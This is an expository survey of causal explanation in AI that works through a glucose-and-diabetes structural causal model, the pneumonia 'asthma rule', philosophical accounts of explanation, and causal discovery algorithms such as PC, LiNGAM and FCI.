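# Causally understandable AI: explaining predictions through mechanisms, causal structure and the effects of interventions

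## What it means to understand a prediction causally

Causally understandable AI is artificial intelligence whose predictions people can trace to causes. A person understands a prediction causally when she can say what produced it and what would change under an intervention in the model or in the part of the world it describes. The subject draws on explainable AI, a branch of computer science that develops methods for showing why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. It also draws on causal inference, which developed in statistics, economics, epidemiology and computer science and provides rules for distinguishing causes from correlations. The subject matters to philosophers of science too, who were debating the nature of explanation and understanding long before neural networks existed. Beisbart (2022) points out in *Philosophy of science at sea* that what counts as an interpretable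 model depends on what explanation and understanding are.

### A blood test after breakfast

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use an example small enough to work through by hand. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to find out whether she has diabetes. The doctor told her to fast, but she ate breakfast anyway. The measured value G follows the equation

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U

Here C is the carbohydrate in her breakfast, in grams. Y is 1 if she has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is noise, which covers everything else that affects the reading. Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes. C averages 60 grams with a standard deviation of 25, and U averages zero with a standard deviation of 10. (Martin and Haufe give the spread of the noise only as 10, but their later formulas are correct only if that is a standard deviation.) A machine-learning model predicts Y from G and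 C.

Together these statements form a structural causal model (SCM), a set of variables that are each computed by an equation from their direct causes and a noise term. C and Y have no causes inside the SCM, so their noise terms alone determine their values. The equation for G is a mechanism, the process by which causes produce a variable's value. The causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and it must contain no cycles. Here the graph is C → G ← Y.

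G is a collider because two arrows meet at it. Breakfast and diabetes, its two causes, are unrelated in this population, but holding G fixed makes them associated. If two patients both have a reading of 140, one after a slice of toast and the other after a stack of pancakes, the second is less likely to have diabetes because the pancakes account for much of the reading. Someone who looked only at the model's behaviour might conclude that pancakes protect against diabetes, and Martin and Haufe show that a standard method for scoring a model's inputs can lead to that mistake.

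A confounder, which is a common cause of two variables, also produces a misleading association because it makes them go together even if neither affects the other. The example has no confounder of breakfast and diabetes, but age would be one if older patients both ate less in the morning and had diabetes more often. Small breakfasts would then predict diabetes, but serving people bigger ones would not prevent it.

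### Seeing a high reading and causing one

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to x from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. This means replacing the equation for X in an SCM with the constant x, and removing every arrow into X from the graph while keeping all other arrows.

A numerical example illustrates the difference between seeing and doing. Readings of patients without diabetes centre on 85 + 0.4·60 = 109, and those of patients with diabetes on 149. In both groups the standard deviation is about 14, with breakfast and noise each contributing half of the variance. By Bayes' rule, a patient with a reading of 140 has diabetes with probability P(Y = 1 | G = 140) ≈ 0.61, four times the base rate, so a high reading is good evidence of diabetes.

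Now suppose a nurse infuses glucose until the reading reaches 140. The infusion replaces the equation for G and so removes the arrow from Y to G, leaving no path from G to Y. So P(Y = 1 | do(G = 140)) = 0.15, the same as for an untested patient. This answer depends on the graph, and someone who believed that a spike in glucose causes diabetes would draw an arrow from G to Y and get a different probability.

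For breakfast, observing a value and setting it give the same average reading, because C has no arrows pointing into it for an intervention to remove. Patients who happen to eat 60 grams have an average reading of 115, and so would patients whom the clinic made to eat 60 grams. If age affected both breakfast and diabetes, as imagined above, the two averages would differ.

### Three levels of question

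The computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation sorts questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. One patient, for example, ate 60 grams and has a reading of 140.

"How probable is diabetes, given a reading of 140?" is a question of association. From the reading alone, the answer is the 61 per cent just calculated, which could be estimated from enough patient records without any theory of what causes what. Predictive models ordinarily work at this level. According to Martin and Haufe, so do most methods for explaining them.

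At the level of intervention, the doctor might ask what readings to expect if the clinic made patients like this one fast. Setting C to zero gives an average of 85 + 40·0.15 = 91, which is 24 lower than the average when C is set to 60 grams. This difference is an intervention effect, the difference in an outcome between two settings of a variable imposed from outside. Estimating it requires either an experiment or records combined with assumptions about the graph.

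The counterfactual question is what her own reading would have been this morning if she had skipped breakfast. Of her 140, the constant accounts for 85 and breakfast for 24, so diabetes and noise together account for the remaining 31. Skipping breakfast would have changed neither, so her reading would have been 85 + 31 = 116. The figure of 91 for the average fasting patient is wrong for her, because whatever else raised her reading this morning would still have been there. No experiment can confirm the 116 directly, since nobody can run the same morning twice. It depends on the equation, including the assumption that noise adds to the other terms.

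### What an explanation has to supply

The philosophical case for treating answers to such questions as explanations comes largely from James Woodward. On his account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability distribution. Explaining E requires a true causal generalisation that links C to E, and the actual value of C. Together, these must let us derive E and work out how E would have differed had C been different. Woodward calls the second requirement answering "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

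This requirement rules out some bad explanations. A man who takes birth control pills does not become pregnant, but the pills do not explain this, because he would not become pregnant if he stopped taking them. The requirement also gives explanation a direction. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining The Behavior Of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms With Causal Learning*, cite the philosophers' example of a flagpole, whose height explains the length of its shadow even though either length can be calculated from the other. Likewise, diabetes explains a high reading, but the reading does not explain the diabetes. A model that predicts Y from G can be very accurate, but it is inferring a cause from its effect, like someone who calculates the pole's height from its shadow.

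On Woodward's account, an explanation does not need a law of nature. Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of a plant whose height is a weighted sum of the water and fertiliser it receives, plus an error term, which is the same form as the glucose equation. The formula is nothing like a law, but it explains the plant's height if it correctly predicts what more water would do. A relationship explains more if it holds under a wider range of interventions, because it can then be used to answer more what-if questions. Hooke's law holds for a spring only until the spring is stretched too far, and the glucose equation's coefficient of 0.4 would presumably stop holding well before someone ate a kilogram of sugar at breakfast.

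Sani and colleagues apply this to AI, proposing that explaining a black-box model's output means finding which human-interpretable features causally affect it. They simulated a person who responds to pictures containing vertical bars or circles, and trained a neural network to predict the response from the pixels. The network was right on 81 per cent of 2,000 new images. Circles also made rectangles more likely to appear, so rectangles were correlated with the network's output without causing it. A ranking of features by correlation would have listed rectangles as important. When the researchers removed the circle labels to mimic the incomplete labelling of real data, their analysis still attributed the rectangles' association with the output to a hidden common cause. They inferred this from patterns of dependence in the data. Adding rectangles to the pictures and running the network again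 would test the claim more directly.

Other philosophers hold that to explain something is to describe the parts of the mechanism behind it, how they are organised, and how they produce the outcome together. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes this as looking back to a thing's causes and inward to the organised capacities of its components. The standard example is the nerve impulse, which biologists explain by describing the cell membrane, its ion channels, and the order in which they open and close. On this view, a randomised trial can establish that a drug brings recovery but still explain very little, because it leaves out how the drug works.

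Woodward would accept the glucose equation as an explanation because it implies that ten more grams of carbohydrate raise the reading by 4. A mechanist would find it inadequate because it leaves out digestion and insulin. People who work with SCMs call each equation a mechanism, but they use the word more loosely than mechanists do.

The disagreement matters in practice for explaining AI models. An auditor who follows Woodward can explain a model without examining its internals, by changing one input at a time and recording what happens to the output. A mechanist would want to know what the parts inside the network do and how each affects the next. But Carl Craver, a leading mechanist, uses Woodward's account of causation to decide which parts belong to a mechanism, so a mechanistic explanation still depends on claims about what would happen if someone interfered with each part. The remaining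 dispute is over how much lower-level detail an explanation needs. Craver regards even Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve impulse as a "mechanism sketch", because it left out the molecular workings of the ion channels. His critics reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation.

It seems sensible to choose the type of explanation according to its purpose. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) reviews the main philosophical accounts and reaches a similar view, that different types of explanation may be best for different goals. A doctor deciding whether to repeat a blood test needs to know how breakfast affects the reading, while an engineer repairing a faulty network needs to know which part is at fault.

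### Open weights and accurate predictions

Knowing every detail of a neural network does not necessarily mean understanding it. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple arithmetic, and training adjusts the numbers used in that arithmetic, called weights. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Researchers have a complete description of this network, but they cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog beyond pointing to its weights and operations.

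*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) describes the same situation using distinctions from the philosopher Kathleen Creel. Algorithmic transparency means knowing which algorithm a system runs, and structural transparency means knowing how the system's parts carry out that algorithm. A deep network lacks both even when every weight is public, because its algorithm emerged in training and no programmer wrote it.

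Anyone who has a network's weights can change an input or a weight and compute the result, so every what-if question about the network has an answer. This is awkward for Woodward's account. His critics argue more generally that if explanations are better the more such questions they answer, the most detailed explanation should always be preferred. I think the best reply is that an explanation's value depends on what a person can do with the answers.

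*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term pragmatic understanding for a scientist's ability to predict a system's characteristic behaviour without exact calculation and to intervene on it successfully. The paper applies this idea to the training process, but it applies equally well to the trained network. Someone who has to run the network to find out what it will do is using it only as a simulator, whereas someone who sees the coefficient 0.4 knows at once that 50 extra grams of carbohydrate add 20 to the reading.

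A record of accurate predictions doesn't establish how well people understand an AI model or how far the model helps them understand the world. Beisbart (2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, discusses AlphaFold 2, a deep-learning model that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, a high fraction of them very accurately. He writes that, given this record, it seems fair to say that people are justified in believing its next prediction. He treats both kinds of understanding as separate questions.

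In the glucose example, a second SCM can produce exactly the same data. C comes first, G is then drawn from the distribution of readings after such a breakfast, and Y comes last, with the probability of diabetes found among patients with that G and C in the original population. The arrows now run from G and C into Y. Because records from the two populations have the same distribution, the best possible predictor and its accuracy are the same for both. Yet forcing the reading to 140 leaves the probability of diabetes at 15 per cent in the first population and raises it to about 73 per cent in the second. The second SCM is contrived, since the direct effect of breakfast on diabetes has to cancel its effect through glucose exactly, but accuracy cannot rule it out without an assumption about causes.

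*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) uses the history of astronomy to illustrate the gap between prediction and understanding. Tycho Brahe could predict where Mars would be by interpolating between his observations. Kepler understood more because he derived the positions from an ellipse, and Newton understood more still because he derived the ellipse from an inverse-square force.

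Freeborn asks whether a network can understand the world, which is a separate question from whether people can understand the network. He sets four conditions for such understanding. The system must contain an adequate model of some aspect of its target, the model must track the property in question without memorising it, stable links must connect the model's terms to things in the target, and the system must be able to derive its predictions from the model. He argues that deep-learning systems often meet these conditions, but that their understanding is "fractured", consisting of locally reliable pieces that do not add up to a small set of reusable principles.

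A well-trained glucose predictor could plausibly pass all four tests. It would track how diabetes is associated with readings and breakfasts, and it would work for new patients from the same population. Freeborn mentions a stronger kind of understanding, causal understanding, which requires a system to represent P(p | do(X = x)), where p is the property of interest, but he leaves its development to others. The predictor doesn't have causal understanding, because it learns only P(Y | G, C) from data that don't include the nurse's infusion.

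## Deciding whether to explain the model or the world

A doctor using the glucose predictor might ask what breakfast does. She could be asking how the prediction changes when someone edits the breakfast entry, how the prediction changes when the patient eats breakfast, or how eating breakfast affects the patient's chance of having diabetes. These questions have different correct answers.

### One breakfast, three answers

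Suppose a patient has a reading of 125 and her record shows no breakfast. A well-trained predictor approximates the probability from Bayes' rule. In odds form, the rule multiplies the odds of diabetes before the test by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the reading is with diabetes than without it. With a base rate of 15 per cent, the odds before the test are 0.15/0.85 ≈ 0.176, and knowing C alone does not change them.

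To find the likelihood ratio, subtract the constant and the contribution of breakfast from the reading, which leaves r = G − 85 − 0.4·C. This remainder equals 40·Y + U. It centres on 40 in patients with diabetes and on 0 in everyone else, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. Dividing one normal density by the other gives

exp(−(r − 40)²/200) / exp(−r²/200) = exp(0.4·r − 8)

With C = 0, r is 40 and the ratio is e⁸ ≈ 2,981. The odds become 0.176 × 2,981 ≈ 526, a probability of 99.8 per cent. If C is changed to 60 while G stays at 125, r falls to 16, the ratio to e^(−1.6) ≈ 0.20 and the odds to about 0.036, so the probability is 3.4 per cent. This is the right calculation for an auditor who wants to know how the predictor uses C. It is also right for a nurse who discovers that the patient had eaten 60 grams, because correcting the record doesn't change the measured reading.

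If the patient really eats 60 grams before the test, however, G rises by 24 to 149. The remainder is 149 − 85 − 24 = 40, as it was when she fasted, and the prediction stays at 99.8 per cent. The cancellation is exact for any breakfast. Written as log odds, the prediction is

0.4·G − 0.16·C − 43.7

so each gram of carbohydrate subtracts 0.16 directly and adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 by raising G.

Breakfast does not affect her diabetes. The graph has no path of arrows from C to Y, so P(Y = 1 | do(C = 0)) and P(Y = 1 | do(C = 60)) are both 0.15.

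People can be misled when they ask for one of these answers and get another. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) warns that words like "reasons" and "decision factors" can lead people to read a description of a model as an account of causes in the world. A screen that lists "no breakfast" as a reason for the 99.8 per cent would be accurate about the predictor, but a patient could take it as advice to eat more.

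The word "importance" causes similar confusion. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, propose first defining what makes an input irrelevant. On their definitions, breakfast is relevant to the prediction function, because the output changes with C. It is irrelevant by simple association, because C and Y are independent, but relevant once G is known, and leaving it out would make predictions worse. Breakfast is causally irrelevant to diabetes, and so is G, as the glucose infusion showed, so the predictor relies entirely on two inputs that have no effect on what it predicts. Raskutti and colleagues conclude that researchers should not swap methods for scoring inputs, or benchmark them against one another, unless the methods target the same kind of relevance.

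An explanation can also be about the world without being causal. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, König and colleagues (2022) fit a line to school grades and find that each extra point in Portuguese goes with 0.77 more points in mathematics. This is a fact about the students, but it does not show whether extra Portuguese lessons would raise anyone's mathematics grade. They argue that interpretation methods can reveal such facts if they evaluate the model on realistic data, but that without further assumptions these facts are only associations.

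### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a project on cost-effective health care compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and low-risk ones could be treated at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. A score of 1 means ranking every patient who died above every survivor, and 0.5 is chance. But a less accurate system, which learned readable rules, produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying.

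Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than pneumonia patients in general, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. Another reason, according to Caruana (2017), is that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected for asthma, but they could not know what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, in which anyone could see and change the weight on asthma.

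Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 of these patients, about 11 per cent of whom had died. They trained a model that adds up a separate curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, but asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did too, and the researchers suspected that earlier or more aggressive care was again the reason.

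The asthma rule was a faithful explanation of what the models computed, and it described the records correctly. It failed as a guide to treatment because past risk depended on past care:

P(death | asthma) = Σ P(death | asthma, care) × P(care | asthma)

The sum runs over the kinds of care a patient might get. In the records, intensive care had most of the weight for patients with asthma. Sending them home would shift the weight to home treatment, where their risk could be far higher. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes what such a model predicts as risk "under current care". The hospital needed P(death | asthma, do(care = home)) instead. Records of asthmatic patients treated at home, if there were any, might not have been enough to estimate it, because doctors had presumably kept the sickest in hospital.

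This also limits what editing the model can achieve. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it treats asthma as harmless, yet they say asthmatics have a much higher risk if not hospitalised. Redrawing it requires knowing how much higher, which the records do not show. A readable model let experts notice the problem, but explaining it required knowing how hospitals treat asthma.

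The same mistake is possible with much larger datasets. Van Geloven and colleagues examine a model of cardiovascular risk built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. The model gives one hypothetical woman taking blood-pressure medication a five-year risk of 11 per cent, which falls to 8 per cent if only the medication entry is changed to "no". It would be dangerous for her to stop her tablets on this basis, because earlier high blood pressure probably led to the prescriptions and also raised the risk. In another model, based on more than 17 million adults in the United Kingdom, smokers appeared less likely to die of covid-19. The model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking can cause, and this hid part of the harm. As a result, policy-makers in France nearly excluded smokers from measures to shield vulnerable people.

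### Karimi's six questions

Karimi (2026) argues in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* that researchers disagree about explanations because they have not agreed on a causal model to judge them against. He sorts the aims of explainable AI into six questions about data, models and decisions, where a decision is any output of an AI system.

| Subject | Karimi's question | In the glucose example |
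|---|---|---|
| Data | What explains the distribution of the data? | Why do readings vary as they do? |
| Data | What underlying factors generate the data? | What besides diabetes affects a reading? |
| Model | How does the model transform inputs into outputs? | How does the prediction depend on G and C? |
| Model | How do the model's internal mechanisms function? | Which parts of the network correct for breakfast? |
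| Decision | Why does the model make a specific decision for a given input? | Why is this patient's prediction 99.8 per cent? |
| Decision | Why would the decision differ if the input had been different? | What if C had been 60? |

The list is useful, but its last question is ambiguous, as the glucose example shows. If C had been 60 because the record was corrected, the prediction would have been 3.4 per cent, but if C had been 60 because the patient had eaten, it would have been 99.8 per cent. Karimi wants advice to a rejected loan applicant to account for the real consequences of an action, since getting a degree also changes a person's age and salary. An auditor would want to know how the prediction changes when only the recorded value changes.

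He also matches the three subjects to the three levels of Pearl's ladder, with data at association, models at intervention and decisions at counterfactuals. This treats the choice of what to explain and the choice of causal level as one choice. Whether an asthmatic patient would survive at home is a question about both the world and an intervention, so it has no obvious place in the table.

Karimi then offers a sufficiency theorem and a necessity theorem. The first is that anyone who has the unique true SCM of the process that generated the data can answer all six questions accurately and completely, provided that the graph has no cycles, there are no unmeasured confounders and the noise variables are well defined. The second is that anyone whose SCM differs from the true one in a single equation, or in the distribution of its noise, will get at least one question wrong. The second theorem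 also requires that any two different SCMs under consideration give different answers to at least one of the six questions.

Much of this follows from the definitions. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that exactly matches what the true SCM predicts, so anyone who has the true SCM can answer accurately by working out its predictions. The substantive claim, that an SCM determines the answers at all three levels, comes from Pearl. The necessity theorem then takes one line to prove, because a different SCM is assumed to give a different answer somewhere, and any answer that differs from the true SCM's is wrong by definition.

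The assumption is also easy to violate. If we change + U to − U in the glucose equation, we get a different SCM, but the answers to all questions about breakfast, diabetes and readings stay the same at all three levels, because the noise is symmetric around zero. The theorem holds only for classes of SCMs that exclude such pairs or count each pair as one SCM.

Karimi replies that his result is an ideal to aim for, "not a tautology", and compares it to the best possible classifier, which researchers approximate but never have. The comparison only partly works, because researchers can test two classifiers on new data to see which is better, but they couldn't tell the glucose SCM from its contrived rival, in which glucose causes diabetes, however many new patient records they collected.

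No single user needs all six answers. An auditor who edits C can run the predictor without knowing anything about human metabolism. A doctor who wonders whether breakfast causes diabetes needs to know that no path of arrows leads from C to Y, but can ignore the coefficient of 0.4. Karimi accepts that how much causal knowledge a user needs depends on their objective, and that explanations based on correlation may be enough for spotting patterns, biases or anomalies.

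### Is there one true causal model?

A more basic objection is that there may be no unique true SCM. Kungurtsev, Christov Moore and colleagues (2026), in *"Cause" is Mechanistic Narrative within Scientific Domains*, use the method of ordinary language philosophy, which is to look for a word's meaning in how people use it. They find that physicists, biologists and social scientists mean different things by "cause", though all use it to describe the mechanisms that matter most in the systems they study. In physics and engineering, equations can capture a mechanism completely. But organisms exchange matter and signals with their surroundings and work at several scales at once, so a graph of measured variables leaves much out.

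Kungurtsev and colleagues mainly criticize causal machine learning that infers a graph from statistical independences in data. These methods typically assume causal sufficiency, meaning that the data include every common cause of the measured variables, and they say this rarely holds. They also report that they could not find any paper using real data in which the graph passed all of its independence tests. They consider the methods useful as statistics, but would make firm causal claims in medicine or social science only when several kinds of evidence agree.

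The critique weakens Karimi's theorems more than it weakens SCMs in general. Even the glucose example depends on a choice of variables, since it treats diabetes as present or absent and ignores how long ago the patient ate. An SCM with blood insulin measured every minute could be equally true and would suit a different purpose. Karimi says that no single choice of variables is correct for everyone, which is hard to reconcile with a single true SCM.

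But a causal question can be clear even when people use the word "cause" differently. Lung specialists and economists may mean different things by it, but the question of whether more asthmatic patients would die if hospitals sent them home still has an answer. An SCM is a good way to write down the assumptions behind a proposed answer, and experts can supply those assumptions from their knowledge of physiology or hospital practice, without inferring them from independence tests.

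### Evidence that links a model to the world

If no one can certify a complete causal model, an explanation of the world has to rest on more limited evidence. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) argues that scientists can learn about a phenomenon from a neural network without knowing in detail how the network works. The obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

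Sullivan compares three networks that are about equally opaque. One classifies photographs of skin as showing melanoma or healthy moles. Dermatologists already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy, at least on white skin, which most of its training images showed. Another, called Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications, perhaps because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups. Sullivan thinks this suggests that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests.

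In her third case, researchers trained a network to guess sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs of each person, it could tell a gay man from a straight man in 91 per cent of pairs. The researchers took this as support for a theory that hormones in the womb influence both faces and orientation. But the network also picked up grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones, so its accuracy showed that orientation could be predicted from the photographs without establishing why.

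Sullivan is right that looking inside the network would not have tested the hormone theory. Her comparison is less convincing as a reason not to look inside networks, because medical knowledge about moles supports an explanation of the network's output only if the network uses the features dermatologists know about. If it relied on rulers or pen marks in the photographs, someone would have to examine its behaviour to find out.

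Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, agrees that something is missing, but argues that machine-learning models are already empirically grounded and that scientists lack knowledge of the causal mechanisms behind the dependencies the models find. She calls this "mechanism uncertainty". The asthma case fits her description well. Thousands of records connected the model to real patients, but the asthma rule left out the fact that intensive care produced the low death rate. Sullivan could count that fact as part of the link, since she too wants evidence about the phenomenon's causes, but with Jensen's term a researcher knows more precisely what to look for.

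### Choosing the question before the method

The choice of method can wait until the person asking for an explanation has settled four things.

1. Name the user. An engineer, a doctor and a patient can all ask "why is the risk low?" and need different answers.
2. Name the action that depends on the answer. van Geloven and colleagues want developers of medical prediction models to specify the treatment decision before they build anything. If no action depends on the answer, a description of associations may be enough.
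3. Name the system that the action would change. Correcting a record changes the predictor's input, whereas eating breakfast changes the patient and, through her, the input.
4. Name the level of the question: association, intervention or counterfactual.

For the engineer in the pneumonia project, the action is correcting the model, so the system is the model itself, and the level is intervention. She can answer her question by switching the asthma input on and off, and attribution methods extend this kind of check to many inputs at once. For the admitting doctor, the action is sending a patient home, and the system is the patient under a kind of care that may barely appear in the records. Her question is also about an intervention, but to answer it she needs a trial, or an estimate from records based on defensible assumptions about why past patients received the care they did.

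## Finding the causal graph

The admitting doctor could draw her assumptions about past care as a causal graph, with an arrow from asthma to intensive care and another from intensive care to survival. The arrows could come from experts, experiments, or an algorithm that searches patient records for patterns of dependence.

Experts can supply arrows that no dataset reveals, and they are often the only people who know what the records leave out, but they disagree with one another. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph of Alzheimer's disease with 11 variables, such as age, education and brain volume. Five specialists each drew a version, and the versions differed substantially. The final graph kept any arrow that at least two of the five had drawn.

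Experiments give the best evidence for an arrow. If a clinic picks patients at random to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate and their readings are 24 higher than those of patients who fasted, no confounder can explain the difference. But nobody can assign diabetes to people at random or rerun the last century's weather. An algorithm needs only existing records and can check thousands of possible arrows, but it relies on assumptions that the records cannot fully test.

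### The PC algorithm

PC, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts by connecting every pair of variables with a line. It deletes a line whenever a statistical test finds the two variables independent, either outright or with other variables held fixed. Given enough records of breakfast (C), glucose (G) and diabetes (Y), it would proceed as follows.

1. C and Y are independent, so PC deletes the line between them.
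2. C and G are dependent, even among patients with the same diabetes status, so their line stays.
3. G and Y are dependent, even among patients who ate the same breakfast, so their line stays too.
4. This leaves C — G — Y. If G passed an effect from one to the other, or caused both, C and Y would be associated until PC held G fixed. They were independent without that, so both arrows must point into G.

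The result is the correct graph, C → G ← Y, and finding it required no interventions. The records also show the dependence that a collider creates. Among patients with the same reading, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes.

PC assumes faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only where the graph's missing arrows make them so, never because two effects cancel. The contrived SCM described earlier, in which glucose causes diabetes, breaks this assumption. It produces the same records, so PC would return the same graph, which would be wrong. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) point out in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that faithfulness is untestable. It is usually plausible because exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence, but a body that regulates its own glucose is the kind of system in which effects cancel.

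### Graphs that data cannot distinguish

Suppose two clinics each record the size of a patient's breakfast C, the glucose reading G and the insulin dose D that a nurse gives. In the first clinic, patients eat before the reading, and the nurse chooses the dose from it, which makes a chain, C → G → D. In the second, the nurse takes the reading before breakfast and uses it to decide both the dose and how much the patient may eat, which makes a fork, C ← G → D.

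In both clinics, breakfast and dose are associated overall but unrelated among patients with the same reading. PC therefore returns C — G — D without arrowheads for either clinic, and more records would not help. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent. The difference between them matters for interventions, because serving a bigger breakfast leads to more insulin in the chain but has no effect on the dose in the fork. Knowing whether the patients ate before or after the reading is enough to tell the two graphs apart.

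### Direction from the shape of the noise

LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) can find the direction of an arrow between just two variables. Suppose that half of a group of patients without diabetes fasted and half ate 60 grams, and that the noise is +10 or −10 with equal probability. There are then four possible readings. The table gives the errors of the best-fitting straight line in each direction.

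| Reading | Carbohydrate (g) | Error when predicting the reading from carbohydrate | Error when predicting carbohydrate from the reading (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | −10 | +2.5 |
| 95 | 0 | +10 | −27 |
| 99 | 60 | −10 | +27 |
| 119 | 60 | +10 | −2.5 |

In the true direction, the errors are +10 or −10 whatever the patient ate. In the reverse direction, the errors are small for extreme readings and large for mid-range ones, so they depend on the reading. LiNGAM chooses the direction in which the errors are independent of the supposed cause.

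If breakfast and noise both followed normal (Gaussian) distributions, the errors would be independent in both directions, so LiNGAM could not identify the causal direction. LiNGAM also requires linear effects and no hidden common causes, according to Reisach and colleagues' summary of the theory. A different method can infer direction from curved relationships, even when the noise is Gaussian.

### Hidden common causes

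If age affected both breakfast and diabetes and nobody recorded it, C and Y would be associated. PC would then keep all three lines and could not put an arrowhead on any of them, so the failure would at least be visible. It would be worse if a hidden condition raised both glucose and the risk of diabetes, while diabetes itself had no effect on glucose. The independences would be the same as before, so PC would draw a false arrow from Y to G. For LiNGAM, a hidden common cause usually leaves the errors dependent in both directions, so neither direction fits, but an algorithm that has to pick one will still do so.

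FCI (fast causal inference), a relative of PC, allows for hidden common causes and draws weaker conclusions. Applied to the glucose records, it would rule out glucose as a cause of either breakfast or diabetes, but leave open whether diabetes raises glucose or shares a hidden cause with it. The first result is enough for the nurse with the glucose infusion, because it implies that forcing the reading up will not give anyone diabetes.

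Sani and colleagues used FCI in their picture experiment, where it attributed the link between rectangles and the network's output to a hidden cause. They labeled each picture with features that people can name, added the network's output as one more variable, and constrained FCI so that the output could not cause anything in the picture. An arrow from a feature to the output marks a cause, and a double-headed arrow marks a hidden common cause. An arrow with a small circle at its tail means that FCI cannot rule out either.

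They tried this on a network that sorted photographs of birds into nine groups with 87 per cent accuracy. When they repeated the analysis on 50 resampled datasets, wing shape and wing pattern were the features, out of 26, most consistently identified as causes or possible causes of the output. For a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays with about 75 per cent accuracy, the consistently identified features were collapsed lung tissue, infiltration and fluid around the lungs.

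These answers make medical sense, but the X-ray result is weaker than it looks because the comparison images all came from patients whose reports listed no findings. Every image labelled with fluid was therefore also a pneumonia case. A network that recognised pneumonia by some other sign would still have produced outputs associated with fluid.

### Tests against a known graph

Researchers rarely know the true graph of a real system, so they usually test discovery algorithms on simulated data. Reisach and colleagues showed that these tests can be misleading. In a typical simulation, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, so variance builds up along the arrows. In their simulations, which followed common practice, more than 94 per cent of directed paths led from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one.

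One deliberately naive algorithm sorts the variables by variance and then regresses each one on those before it. It matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two leading algorithms of the time. Rescaling every variable to the same variance made the naive algorithm no better than a random ordering and made NOTEARS far worse. PC and the later version of LiNGAM do not use variances in this way.

Sorting by variance is unreliable on real data because variance depends on the units of measurement. In the glucose example, breakfast in grams has a variance of 625 and the reading has a variance of about 404, so sorting would put the effect before its cause. With breakfast in ounces, its variance falls below 1 and the order comes out right. On the Sachs dataset of signalling proteins in human immune cells, variance agreed with the accepted causal order on 57 per cent of paths, compared with 50 per cent expected by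 chance. The accepted order is itself uncertain, because several researchers have challenged the Sachs graph, according to *Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression* (2026).

*The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two physical devices built to get around this problem. One is a tunnel with a coloured light source, two rotating polarisers and light sensors. The other is a wind tunnel with fans, a hatch and barometers. A computer sets the controls and records the measurements. The researchers know most of the arrows in the causal graphs from physics and confirmed them with randomised experiments.

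For the light tunnel, one algorithm used observational data and another used data that included interventions. Both found the strong, linear effects of the light source on the sensors. Both did poorly on the polarisers, whose effect is nonlinear, and on some small extra lamps, whose effect is visible only when the main light is dim or the polarisers block it. For the wind tunnel, PCMCI+, an algorithm for time series, did about as well as random guessing, although the data were of the kind it was designed for.

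Newer methods have done better. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Additive Models with Optimization and Statistical Guarantees* (2025) presents an algorithm that can fit curves and that beat its competitors on an eight-variable version of the light tunnel. An algorithm that succeeds in the chambers may still fail on a cell or a hospital, but there is little reason to trust one elsewhere if it fails on a box of lamps and sensors.

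*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested 18 methods on 1,200 simulated SCMs, 200 of them modelled on real processes or scientific equations. It scored each graph by F1, which combines precision (the share of proposed arrows that are correct) with recall (the share of true arrows found) and equals 1 for a perfect graph. On observational data alone, PC averaged 0.29 and LiNGAM 0.22, while a control that put the variables in random order and ran regressions scored 0.24.

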